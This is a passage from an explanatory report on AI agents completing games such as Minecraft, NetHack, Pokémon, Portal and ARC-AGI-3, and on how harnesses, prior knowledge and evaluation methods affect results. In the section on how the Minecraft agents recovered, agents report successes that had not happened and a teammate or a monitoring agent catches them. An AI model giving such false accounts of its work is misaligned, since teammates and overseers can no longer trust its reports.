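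These systems hardly practised, whereas VPT practised for nearly 27 years of game time, but their builders supplied much of what practice would have taught, including the scripts that moved the player. For the next three years, such systems mostly stayed in the Overworld. Faldor and colleagues note that the systems' longest published achievements were tasks such as obtaining diamond tools.

### Pokémon, with and without a map

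In 2025, Pokémon became a popular test of whether a general-purpose model could finish a long game. Anthropic announced in February that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won three of the eight badges a player needs before the final battles. An older model, Claude 3 Sonnet, had failed to leave the house where the game begins. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent about three days in one cave during a public stream, and it never finished the game.

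Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May, and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 finished the nearly identical Pokémon Red by August. Gemini's hours come from Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, and the hours for o3 and GPT-5 come from the developer who ran those two models.

| Model | Result | Length of run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | three badges | about 35,000 actions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | finished | 813 hours, over 100,000 actions |
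| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | finished | 406.5 hours |
| o3 | finished | 18,184 steps |
| GPT-5 | finished | 6,470 steps |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had much more help from its harness than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, so the table does not show that Gemini was a much better player. Gemini's harness kept a map and labelled individual tiles on it, including doors and ladders. Separate copies of Gemini, each with a narrower prompt, worked out routes, solved boulder puzzles and criticised the current plan. The developer also repeatedly refined the instructions, even adding a reminder to cross water by surfing. Claude's much simpler harness provided screenshots, a notebook and a way to press buttons.

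Comparisons within one developer's project are more reliable. Gemini's second run used the same model as its first but took half as long, after the developer had stopped changing the harness. GPT-5 needed about a third as many steps as o3 in broadly the same setup, so most of the improvement probably came from the model. These step counts can't be compared with Gemini's action counts, because one step may include several button presses.

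A player can recover from nearly every mistake in Pokémon. If the whole team faints, the player loses some money, wakes up at a healing centre and can try the battle again. An agent that makes slow progress will therefore finish eventually, unless it gets stuck in a loop.

### One life in NetHack

A game of NetHack ends when the character dies, and language models initially played it very badly. BALROG is a benchmark of games for language models. Its results page, *NetHack Learning Environment*, uses a scale on which a new game counts as 0% and a win as 100%. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from September 2024, had the highest average in the early results, at 1.57%. The best single game, by Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached only the third dungeon level.

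In January 2026, the blogger Kenny wrote in *Vaguely Aligned* about building a new harness for the game. Several models struggled with it. At the time, Kenny thought the way to win was to craft the perfect interface by hand.

On September 21, GPT-6 Astra won NetHack with a harness it had written. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports neither writing nor reading any of the code. The agent played on a public server through an ordinary text terminal. Its harness added some structure to what was on the screen, let the agent send several moves at once, and used helper programs for tedious work. It also kept the agent's notes in files so that they did not all have to fit into one long conversation. The agent could also read the game's source code, as expert human players often do, because NetHack comes with little explanation of its rules.

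The winning game lasted 37,140 turns. For even a 50% chance of surviving that long, a player must keep the risk of death to about one in 54,000 per turn or less. Hand-written programs in the 2021 contest fell far short of this. Kenny remarks that a model can explain NetHack's dangers well and then fail to apply what it knows. By September, a newer model combined with its own software had largely overcome this failure, at least in one game.

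The win came on the agent's third attempt, and the first had come close. One win in three attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to more than 80%. The agent played a Valkyrie, one of the easier characters. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, dismiss the wins by earlier bots and by Astra as narrow because they depended on lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly characters. They work for Antithesis, which promotes its own search system in the same article, so they have an interest in playing down the other wins. Luck may well have played a part, but three attempts gave Kenny little opportunity to select a lucky game.

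Antithesis's system finds a way to win within five minutes in nearly 80% of the dungeons it tries, but this is a different achievement from Astra's. The system searches for a winning path through a given dungeon, so after a death on one path it can presumably try another, much as Go-Explore used saved games to return to a promising place in Montezuma's Revenge. Astra had to keep one character alive on the first try, as a person would.

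The change between January and September can't be credited to the model alone, because the harness and its author changed too. Running the September model in the January harness, or an older model in Astra's harness, would separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

### Portal, with the game paused

A game can also be hard because it requires quick, precise movement. In Portal, a 3D puzzle game by Valve, the player gets through a series of rooms by shooting linked openings onto walls and floors. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours* describes a September 2026 run by the enthusiast CozyBlaze, in which Astra finished the game without a walkthrough. The agent worked from screenshots and the player's coordinates, according to the technology site tbreak.

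GPT-6 Astra took nearly 24 hours to complete Portal, but only about two of those hours were active play. The game paused whenever the model was thinking, whereas a person playing at normal speed has to plan and move at the same time. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* gives a total of 3,336 tool calls, which the model used to look at the game or act in it, and an equivalent price of $571.18. Each call therefore took an average of 26 seconds, during which the game advanced by about two seconds.

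The run shows that the model could solve the puzzles and aim accurately enough. It gives little reason to expect success in a setting that keeps changing while the model thinks. CozyBlaze did not present the run as a benchmark.

### From an empty inventory to the dragon

Minecraft continues past obtaining a diamond to a fight with the Ender Dragon. To reach the dragon, players first build a portal to the Nether, a dangerous region of fire and lava. There they collect powder from monsters called blazes, which they combine with pearls from creatures called Endermen to make Eyes of Ender. A thrown eye flies towards the nearest stronghold, an underground structure with a portal that takes twelve eyes to open. This portal leads to the End, where the dragon lives. MineDojo, a Minecraft research platform from 2022, listed killing the dragon, starting with no items, among its "moonshot" goals.

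In October 2026, Faldor and colleagues reported that four Gemini 4 Argon agents had completed a game of Minecraft in 27 hours and 14 minutes. Only one paragraph of the agents' instructions was about the game. It gave them the goal and let them decide how to divide the work. The rest, which would have suited any software project, told them to check the result of each action, build reusable tools, record lessons and report honestly. The agents had no list of milestones, no ready-made Minecraft skills and no rewards for intermediate items.

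Each of the four playing agents ran on its own cloud machine with the tools it would use for programming. It kept private notes and could read and add to a shared memory. When an agent's working context became too long, the software compressed it, so the agent had to write down anything it would need later. A fifth agent watched for cheating and false reports but never played. The players also had web search, but there is no sign in their programs or messages that they used it for help with the game.

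| Time since the first program | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | an agent proposes a division of labour |
| 1 hour 42 minutes | the team lights its portal to the Nether |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 15 ender pearls are in a shared chest |
| 10 hours 46 minutes | an agent calculates where the stronghold is |
| 13 hours 17 minutes | the portal to the End is open |
| about 21 hours | an agent works out how to stop the dragon healing |
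| 26 hours 35 minutes | the last healing crystal is gone |
| 27 hours 14 minutes | the dragon is dead |

The team had iron tools, diamonds and the Nether portal in under two hours. This speed was partly luck, because one agent found 55 blocks of lava in a nearby village, and players turn lava into the obsidian needed for the portal. It also came from working in parallel, with one agent digging for diamonds while another smelted iron and a third gathered food. Even so, obtaining a diamond, which had been the whole goal of the MineRL contests, was only a minor early step here.

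Some later solutions were quite sophisticated. Endermen teleport towards a player who looks at them, but they are almost three blocks tall, so three agents built shelters two blocks high and attacked from inside, where the Endermen could not follow. To find the stronghold, one agent threw eyes of ender from two places, recorded each flight every 50 milliseconds and calculated where the two lines crossed. The calculated point was 43 metres from the portal room and 1.3 kilometres from the village.

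The End then took nearly 14 hours, slightly longer than everything before it. The dragon killed the agents 69 times. For much of that time it kept returning to full health because crystals on top of ten tall pillars were healing it. One agent pointed this out about 21 hours into the run, nearly eight hours after the portal had opened. It also realised that the team could reach the crystals without a pickaxe by stacking dirt next to each pillar and climbing up. The team destroyed all ten crystals in four hours and 40 minutes, and the dragon died 39 minutes later.

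Any basic guide to the dragon fight mentions the crystals, and Faldor and colleagues say the model knew a lot about Minecraft from its training. The delay looks like the problem Kenny described in NetHack, where a model fails to use something it almost certainly knows. The delay also made speed on the early stages a poor guide to the total time. Someone who stopped the run after two hours would have seen a team with diamonds and a lit portal, but would have had no evidence about the stage that took more than half the time.

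### How the agents recovered

The four agents died 605 times in all, about once every eleven minutes per player. In Minecraft, a dead player comes back at a bed or the starting point but drops everything they were carrying, and the dropped items vanish after a few minutes. The team took more than six hours to bring blaze powder home from the Nether, partly because one agent burned to death while carrying twelve units of it.

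The closest call came on the way to the stronghold, when one agent drowned eight metres from a teammate while carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender. Two other agents told the teammate exactly where the eyes were and when they would vanish, and the teammate collected all twelve with two and a half minutes to spare. An agent playing alone would have had to get back in time or collect the pearls and powder again.

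The agents also turned failures into written rules. After a flying monster's fireball destroyed a pile of dropped items, one agent posted a warning to the others, and another posted the cause and a fix two minutes later. Between attempts to kill the dragon, they read its internal state from the game and wrote down when to approach it. When the dragon got stuck, they worked out that leaving the End would reset it. A player who dies in the void respawns at home, so all four jumped in within six minutes of each other, which means that at least some of the 605 deaths were deliberate.

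A similar process happened in the code. Of the 2,783 programs the agents wrote, 22% ended in an error. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent discovered a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting function and told the others how to avoid it. A helper function with the fix appears in 655 of the programs. A program could also keep running after its time limit and interfere with the next one, so the agents wrote a counter that made leftover code stop itself. More than half of all the programs refer to this counter.

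Errors in the agents' reports could have been more harmful than errors in their code, because each agent's three teammates relied on its reports. One agent's program announced a success that had not happened, and the agent sent a correction two minutes later. Another agent burned to death and one second later reported that it was returning with twelve blaze powder. A teammate noticed the contradiction within three minutes.

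The agents had outside help from the game server's saves. The server crashed or otherwise restarted six times, and each time it reloaded a copy of the world at most about five minutes old. The saves protected the team from server faults, but the agents could not use them to undo their own mistakes.

### Other runs at the same goal

On September 15, 2026, a single Claude Opus 5 agent in a project by AI Bengineering killed the dragon before the Gemini agents did, as Faldor and colleagues acknowledge. It played on Normal difficulty, where monsters do more damage than on Easy. But it had 37 high-level Minecraft tools, while the Gemini agents had only the standard Mineflayer library and its route-finding plugin and wrote the rest of their code themselves. A third project, which used one model to plan and another to choose actions, won on Peaceful difficulty in a fixed world that speedrunners use.

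Faldor and colleagues therefore add conditions about the tools and the world when they call theirs the first autonomous completion. These conditions matter for judging what the agents did by themselves. The Opus 5 run shows, though, that killing the dragon doesn't require a team. We can't tell from these runs whether four agents are better than one, because the model, the tools and the difficulty also differed.

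Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a Minecraft test in which Astra got further than any other AI system but still had not won after 141 hours. After a creeper, a monster that explodes, blew up its player, the agent spent hours growing potatoes. The test lasted five times as long as the Gemini run. The same model finished Portal and won NetHack that autumn.

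### Evidence from a single run

The evidence for the Gemini team's victory is good. The server logged the victory and every program with its output, and no program used a cheat command. Faldor and colleagues list ways in which the conditions made the game easier. Mineflayer gave the agents data on blocks behind solid rock and on the dragon's internal state, neither of which a human player can see. The game ran on Easy difficulty, where hunger cannot kill a player. Playing from the screen with a mouse and keyboard remains much harder.

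The run cost about $520 at introductory prices, or $1,040 at the standard rate. The four players made about 24,000 calls to the model, which processed 1.35 billion tokens (word fragments) of input and wrote 16 million. The VPT project spent about $160,000 on paid players alone. But that project's budget covered creating a new agent, while the $520 excludes the cost of training Gemini 4 Argon, which is spread over all the model's uses.

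The run includes enough failures to study but only one victory. With 2,783 programs, the error rate of 22% is fairly precise for that team in that world, and the log shows what caused each of the 605 deaths. Faldor and colleagues say the victory came on their first launch, so they did not pick the best of many runs. But if ten groups each tried once and only the winner published, readers would see the same single success. The published report of Astra's failed 141-hour run is useful partly because such reports are rare.

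A success rate would also need a time limit. The Gemini agents could keep playing until they won, and they could recover from nearly everything that went wrong. Under a 24-hour limit, the same run would have counted as a failure, because the dragon was still alive at that point and some of its crystals were still standing.

The causes of the success are even harder to identify, because nobody repeated the run without the shared memory, with one agent instead of four, or with an older model. Such comparisons are affordable at $520 a run. Twenty runs would cost about $10,400 and, if the true success rate were 50%, would measure it to within about 22 percentage points. Another twenty with one component removed would start to show whether that component mattered, but only if its effect was large.

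## Comparisons of interface, supporting software and prior knowledge

The agents that won NetHack and killed the Ender Dragon in 2026 used newer models than their predecessors, but they also had help that could account for part of their success. An interface can report exact positions, so the agent doesn't have to work them out from an image. A harness can supply memory and tools. The model may also have learned about the game from guides in its pretraining data. To measure how much the model contributed, researchers have to change one of these three factors while keeping the model the same. The clearest experiments of this kind use a set of games that had no guides.

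### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026 to test how well a system learns something new. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player gets no explanation of what the keys do or what the goal is. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols. They also checked that the games differed by testing whether one program that solved two games could be much shorter than two separate solutions. Only 25 of the games are public.

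The score depends on how many actions the agent takes as well as on whether it finishes. If the median person who completed a level took h actions and the agent took a, the agent earns

(h/a)²

for that level, up to a cap somewhat above 100%. On a level that took people 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 earns 25%. An agent that hasn't finished after 50 has to stop, and earns nothing. Later levels count for more, so the first level of a five-level game is worth only a fifteenth of the game's score. An agent that completes only that level, with twice as many actions as people needed, scores less than 2% for the game. Scores near zero can therefore hide some real progress, and the formula makes later jumps look more sudden than they were.

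The average person scores below 100%. About ten members of the public tried each game once, and ARC Prize kept the game if at least two of them finished it. In the data accompanying *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%. The baseline for each level is the median among only the people who completed it, so those who got stuck don't affect it.

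The best scores in ARC Prize's ordinary harness rose quickly. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score on private games |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| around the end of July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| early September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

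By mid-November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI at over 97%, and GPT-6.2 at 100%. Several weaker models tested that autumn still scored below 6%. One of them, Inkling 2 Small, scored 2.55% although it had solved 96.5% of the first ARC-AGI test, which consists of static puzzles.

### The same model in two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model in two harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness preserved the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condensed the conversation when it grew too long (compaction).

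| Reasoning effort | Own notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Most reports quoted the comparison of 62.7% with 99.9%, which takes the best score from each column, so the effort settings differ. At the same setting, preserving the reasoning added between 36 and 80 percentage points. It also saved money at every setting. At maximum effort, the full test cost about $17,000 instead of $26,000.

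In the standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because the harness discarded private reasoning but carried the model's visible reply into the next turn. A model that can't reason privately may do more of its thinking in the reply, so more of that thinking is available on the next turn.

OpenAI had noticed the problem in July, while investigating why GPT-5.6 Sol scored so badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the model had to work out the game again before every move, because it could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the oldest moves disappeared too. When OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and enabled compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote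 about a sixth as much text. In OpenAI's harness, Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness.

OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra found an even larger effect. Neither comparison shows how much each setting contributed, because the two settings changed together. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but this is a poor comparison because Sol's figure comes from the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for the official scores.

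It is debatable whether preserved reasoning counts as help. A person playing a puzzle game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, and OpenAI's models normally keep their reasoning during long tasks in its products. The second harness mostly restored Astra's access to its earlier reasoning, which the standard harness had removed, and gave it no information about the games.

Other harnesses contain human knowledge of the games. Researchers at Duke University built one that let the model search and transform its history with Python code, and developed it on three of the public games. On a variant of another game, TR87, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On BP35, the same model scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize put as much human knowledge as it could into a harness for the public games, so its score mainly measures what the builders knew. The harness scored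 95.3%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, while a general-purpose harness with memory and code tools scored 5.2%.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, takes a similar position. According to The Decoder, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer. Allowing these settings makes comparisons between companies less exact, since each company has its own. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

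The harness can't explain most of the rise in 2026. In the standard harness, switching from Sol to Astra added 55 points, while preserving Astra's reasoning at maximum effort added 36. A better harness made a large difference to both models, but it did not bring Sol up to Astra's level. Even with preserved reasoning, Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier games.

It is also becoming harder to separate the model from its harness, because models now write some of their own tools. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, it wrote a different set of programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a route-finder, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and then wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. Both here and in NetHack, where Astra wrote a harness, people supplied the means to run code and Astra worked out what code to write.

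The Pokémon and NetHack runs offer no comparison this well controlled. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, using only images of the screen. Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished Pokémon Blue a year earlier with a map and labelled tiles. So a model no longer needs the map, but we can't tell how much the map helped Gemini, because the model changed as well. A fair test would run Gemini 2.5 Pro again without the map.

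### Exact positions and pixels

The ARC-AGI-3 harness sends each grid as text, so the benchmark doesn't test vision, but the form of the text may matter a great deal. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of characters instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, though it had scored only 0.4% in ARC Prize's official test. The official games were different and harder, and some spatial puzzles did not translate exactly, so the gap overstates the effect of the format. Still, it suggests that Gemini had more trouble reading the grids than working out the rules.

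*ARC-AGI-3* draws the opposite conclusion from the Duke result, arguing that perception wasn't holding Opus 4.6 back, since it could score 97.1% on TR87. But the Duke harness let the model process its observations with code, which may have helped it read the grid. The result shows that a model could get past a perception problem with the right tools, which doesn't rule out that the problem existed.

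The skills an agent needs in Minecraft depend on its interface. Mineflayer handled most of the seeing and moving for the team that killed the dragon. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) describes the trade-off for game testers. Its agent, Buddy, reads the game's internal data and needs no special training. An agent that plays from pixels is better for testing combat that depends on timing, but it needs a specially trained model.

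SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) introduced in November 2025, takes the screen as input and acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse. Its predecessor had learned more than 600 short skills, such as turning left or climbing a ladder. SIMA 2 is built around a Gemini model, so it can also reason about instructions. In a demonstration in ASKA, a game neither version had seen, the first SIMA failed to find a campfire and SIMA 2 found it. The tasks are short and set by a person, and Google DeepMind (2026) still presents SIMA 2 as a companion for players. The demonstration is evidence that control can carry over to a new game, but it provides little evidence about performance over long horizons.

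Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (July 2026) describes Pan, a model that takes its goals as images. Given an image of a finished wall, for example, Pan tries to make the game look like that. It first trained on internet video, treating a later frame as the goal of the frames before it, so any recording could serve as an example of reaching a goal. From this it learned to estimate how likely a given situation is to lead to the goal image. It then trained on a smaller set of recordings that included key presses, whereas Video PreTraining first estimated the key presses for all its videos.

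Pan can fight, search for objects, cross obstacle courses and build structures, even in surroundings unlike any in its training. But it can act only in Minecraft, and someone has to choose each picture. Someone who wanted Pan to get a diamond might still have to supply the milestones.

A team led by Weihao Tan of Nanyang Technological University announced Lumine 2 on December 2, 2026. The first *Lumine* (2025) trained in Genshin Impact and completed a five-hour storyline there. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) reports training on more than 10,000 hours of play across 134 games. The new agent finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours and that of Marvel's Spider-Man 2 in about 23. An average player needs about 27.3 hours for Cyberpunk, according to *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

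Lumine 2's game kept running while the agent decided what to do, whereas Portal paused for Astra. Lumine 2 also ran on the same consumer graphics card as the game. It keeps 24 seconds of recent history and a longer record of several minutes. Zou concludes that low-level control is no longer the main bottleneck, and that the agent's recurring failures come from weak memory and difficulty learning during play.

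Part of the reason an agent with a memory of a few minutes can finish a 24-hour story is probably that these games show the player what to do next. Cyberpunk 2077 displays the current objective and marks its location on the map, much like the prompts that specified which item Dreamer 4 should pursue. Minecraft has no such marker for the stronghold. Cyberpunk takes many hours and actions, but the player has to plan much less of it.

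Faisal notes that the published material on Lumine 2 gives completion times but not how often the agent failed or retried. Kaneko (2026), in *『サイバーパンク2077』を“24時間以内”にクリアする汎用ゲームAIが現れる。でも性能は作品によりけり、結構ドジな一面も*, describes the agent as sometimes quite clumsy and much better at some games than others.

### Knowledge from training

Minecraft, NetHack and Pokémon have thousands of pages of published advice. A sceptic can argue that a language model wins them by recalling that advice, and would be much less capable in a situation nobody had written about. *ARC-AGI-3* argues more generally that reasoning models do well where they know enough about a subject and can check their answers exactly, and badly elsewhere. As evidence of how familiar a test can become to a model, it cites a run in which Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colours for an older ARC test, although the prompt gave only numbers and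 never named the test.

Memorised advice can't fully explain the wins, because earlier models had been trained on much of the same advice and still played NetHack terribly. Either the models' ability to apply this knowledge improved, or the software that helped them apply it did.

Unfamiliar games provide stronger evidence that models can succeed without prior knowledge of a game. In the harness that preserved its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median human finisher on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. It can't have looked up the rules of the private games, so it must have worked them out. OpenAI also reports that Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which was released after the model's knowledge cutoff. But the game is a sequel, so advice about the original probably still helps.

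The longest example is Lumine 2, which finished the main story of Phantom Liberty, an expansion to Cyberpunk 2077 that its gameplay training had left out. The story and missions were new to it, but the expansion shares its controls, combat and style of mission with the main game. Lumine 2 was also built on Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen3.5 model, which may well have been trained on text about the expansion, released in 2023. "Unseen" here therefore means only that the agent had not trained on recordings of the expansion.

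Phantom Blade Zero is a better test of this. *Phantom Blade Zer0 hits 4M sold in three days* (Takahashi, 2026) dates the game's release to about the end of October 2026, so guides written after the release were only weeks old when Lumine 2 appeared. Zou reports hours of meaningful progress in this game too, but does not list it among the games the agent finished.

| Game | Written advice before training | Time a person needs | Best result described here |
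|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft | a great deal | median of 45 hours | finished |
| NetHack | a great deal | tens of thousands of turns | won |
| Phantom Liberty | probably some, but no recordings in gameplay training | many hours | finished |
| Phantom Blade Zero | little | many hours | hours of progress |
| Private ARC-AGI-3 games | none | usually minutes | nearly all levels completed |

Practice at other games may help an agent play a game it has never seen. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on recordings of many games and then trained it further on new ones. The model succeeded up to 52% more often, in relative terms, than one trained on the new games from scratch, a comparison that isolates the value of the earlier training. An agent can bring habits to a new game, such as looking for doors or avoiding red barrels, without having memorised anything about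 it.

The table has no game that is both long and unfamiliar and that an agent has finished, so the sceptic and the optimist can both accept all of this. People who solved an ARC-AGI-3 game usually took about eight minutes. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules, definite goals and outcomes that don't depend on chance. Success in them shows that a model can discover rules quickly, but not that it could keep discovering them for a day, with early mistakes still affecting it hours later.

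We also don't know how much the companies trained their models on similar games. Private games prevent a model from memorising solutions, but a developer could generate thousands of similar puzzles and train on them. *ARC-AGI-3* warns about this and suspects that it happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that its changes to the harness did not target the benchmark, but that statement doesn't cover the model's training.

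Researchers could separate prior knowledge from general ability by changing Minecraft's recipes and monsters' behaviour, then running the same agents in both versions. Agents that took only slightly longer in the altered game could not have relied much on memorised advice, whereas getting stuck at an early step such as the furnace would be good evidence that they had.

### What a failed test can rule out

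The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance an evaluator measures and the best the model can achieve. Sol's score of 13.3% on the public games accurately measured its performance in one harness, but it underestimated what Sol could do by a factor of nearly three, and possibly more, since even 38.3% may not have been its best.

A failed test therefore shows only that this model and harness together didn't succeed under these conditions, in this many attempts. To conclude that the model can't do the task, the evaluator also has to show that no better harness would change the result, which is much harder. A success is easier to interpret, because it shows that the model can do the task with that much help. But if the harness contains the solution, as ARC Prize's did for the public games, even a success is little evidence of the model's ability.

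Evaluators can't correct for the gap by multiplying every score by three, because its size varies with the effort setting and the game. Preserving Astra's reasoning raised its score by a factor of 5.6 at low effort and 1.6 at maximum effort. The Duke harness raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to nearly the maximum on TR87, but on BP35 the model scored zero with and without it. Opus 4.6 may have lacked some ability that BP35 requires, or the game may have needed a different harness, and we can't determine which from these scores.

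OpenAI read the failed attempts and discovered that Sol was missing its memory. Evaluators can do this too, and they can try several harnesses and use the settings that developers recommend. They should also look for tests where a small change to the harness makes a large difference, because an even better harness may then be easy to find.

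## Forecasts compared with outcomes

A forecast about a game can go wrong because the forecaster misjudged the pace of progress, or because an agent succeeded with more or less help than the forecaster assumed. Surveys of AI researchers contain examples of both.

### Games in the expert surveys

In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked several hundred machine-learning researchers when AI would manage each of 32 specific tasks, and published the answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The tasks included some games, but not Minecraft, NetHack or Pokémon. The dates below are the median answers for when AI would have a 50% chance of managing each task.

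| Task | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat professional game testers at all Atari games, with no game-specific knowledge | about 2025 | Agent57 beat the standard human score in all 57 usual games in 2020 | forecast about five years too late |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice | about 2023 | the leading systems still practised for two hours | forecast too early |
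| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, from video of the screen | about 2022 | DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, using game data instead of video | depends on the wording |

Agent57 mastered the Atari games sooner than the researchers forecast, but it needed more practice than they expected, playing for billions of frames. The StarCraft forecast was three years too late if AlphaStar counts, but too early if the agent has to work from video and beat the very best players, a standard AlphaStar did not meet.

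Three games are too few to show a general bias. Patrick Levermore scored the whole list of tasks in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023). Levermore counted ten tasks that AI had managed by early 2023, and the researchers' answers implied nine, so the large errors on individual tasks roughly cancelled out.

Later surveys by Grace's group also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave a 50% chance of this by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. It is too early to score either forecast, but at most one can be accurate, and the surveys were only about a year apart.

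Some predictions are too vague to score. In January 2026, Kenny thought NetHack needed a hand-crafted interface. This was wrong, since the winning agent wrote its own interface, but Kenny had given no date or probability.

Extrapolating scores would not have helped predict when an agent would find a diamond. A straight line fitted to the winning scores in the restricted MineRL contests (61.61, 39.55 and 76.97) rises by less than eight points a year and reaches 547, the score for getting everything except the diamond, in the 2080s. But in the year of the third contest, the winner of the open track averaged 645.55. The line tracks progress under only one set of rules, and a forecaster who wanted to know when any agent would find diamonds needed to consider what would happen under others.

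### When was the first diamond?

The answer ranges from 2020 to 2025, depending on which conditions the agent had to meet.

| Condition | Agent | Published | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings, subtasks adjusted by hand, simplified controls | Skrynnik and colleagues | 2020 | 1 in 1,000 episodes |
| Reward only for the diamond, milestones extracted from recordings | Patil and colleagues | 2020 | 0.1% |
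| Hand-designed actions and rewards, unlimited practice | WinOrGoHome | 2021 | 21% |
| Ordinary mouse and keyboard | VPT | June 2022 | almost 20% |
| No human recordings | DreamerV3 | January 2023 | in 24 of 40 training runs |
| Language model with scripted actions, no training on play | *Ghost in the Minecraft* | May 2023 | 67.5% |
| Recordings only, no practice in the live game | Dreamer 4 | September 2025 | 0.7% |
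| Eight million actions, disguised controls | no entrant | contests of 2020 and 2021 | none |

Whether a 2019 forecast that a learning system would collect a diamond in Minecraft by the end of 2022 would have proved correct depends on the conditions set for the agent. With simplified controls, an agent did it more than two years before the deadline. With a mouse and keyboard, an agent did it six months before. If the agent could not learn from human recordings, the forecast would have missed by about ten days, going by the date of the DreamerV3 paper. If it had to learn from recordings alone, the forecast would have missed by nearly three years.

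The required success rate matters as much as the conditions. Agents found single diamonds in 2020, but none in the table found one in at least half of its attempts until 2023. If a forecast said only "AI will mine a diamond," the date it came true could vary by about five years depending on the conditions and success rate required, which is more than most people's uncertainty about the pace of research.

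### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which gives forecasters a measure with a fixed success rate for software tasks.

METR first determines how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates how long it would take.

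The model then attempts each task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. As METR explains in a review of its method, it fits a logistic curve to the results. The probability of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the 50% horizon and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2, whatever the value of b. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

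t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/b).

At 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if b is 1, and a tenth if b is 0.6.

The suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size to stop large families from dominating. A family of four tasks then counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At the horizon length, agents succeed about half the time on average, but their chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range around its horizon at the time. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed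 on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The 80% horizon and the half-life model

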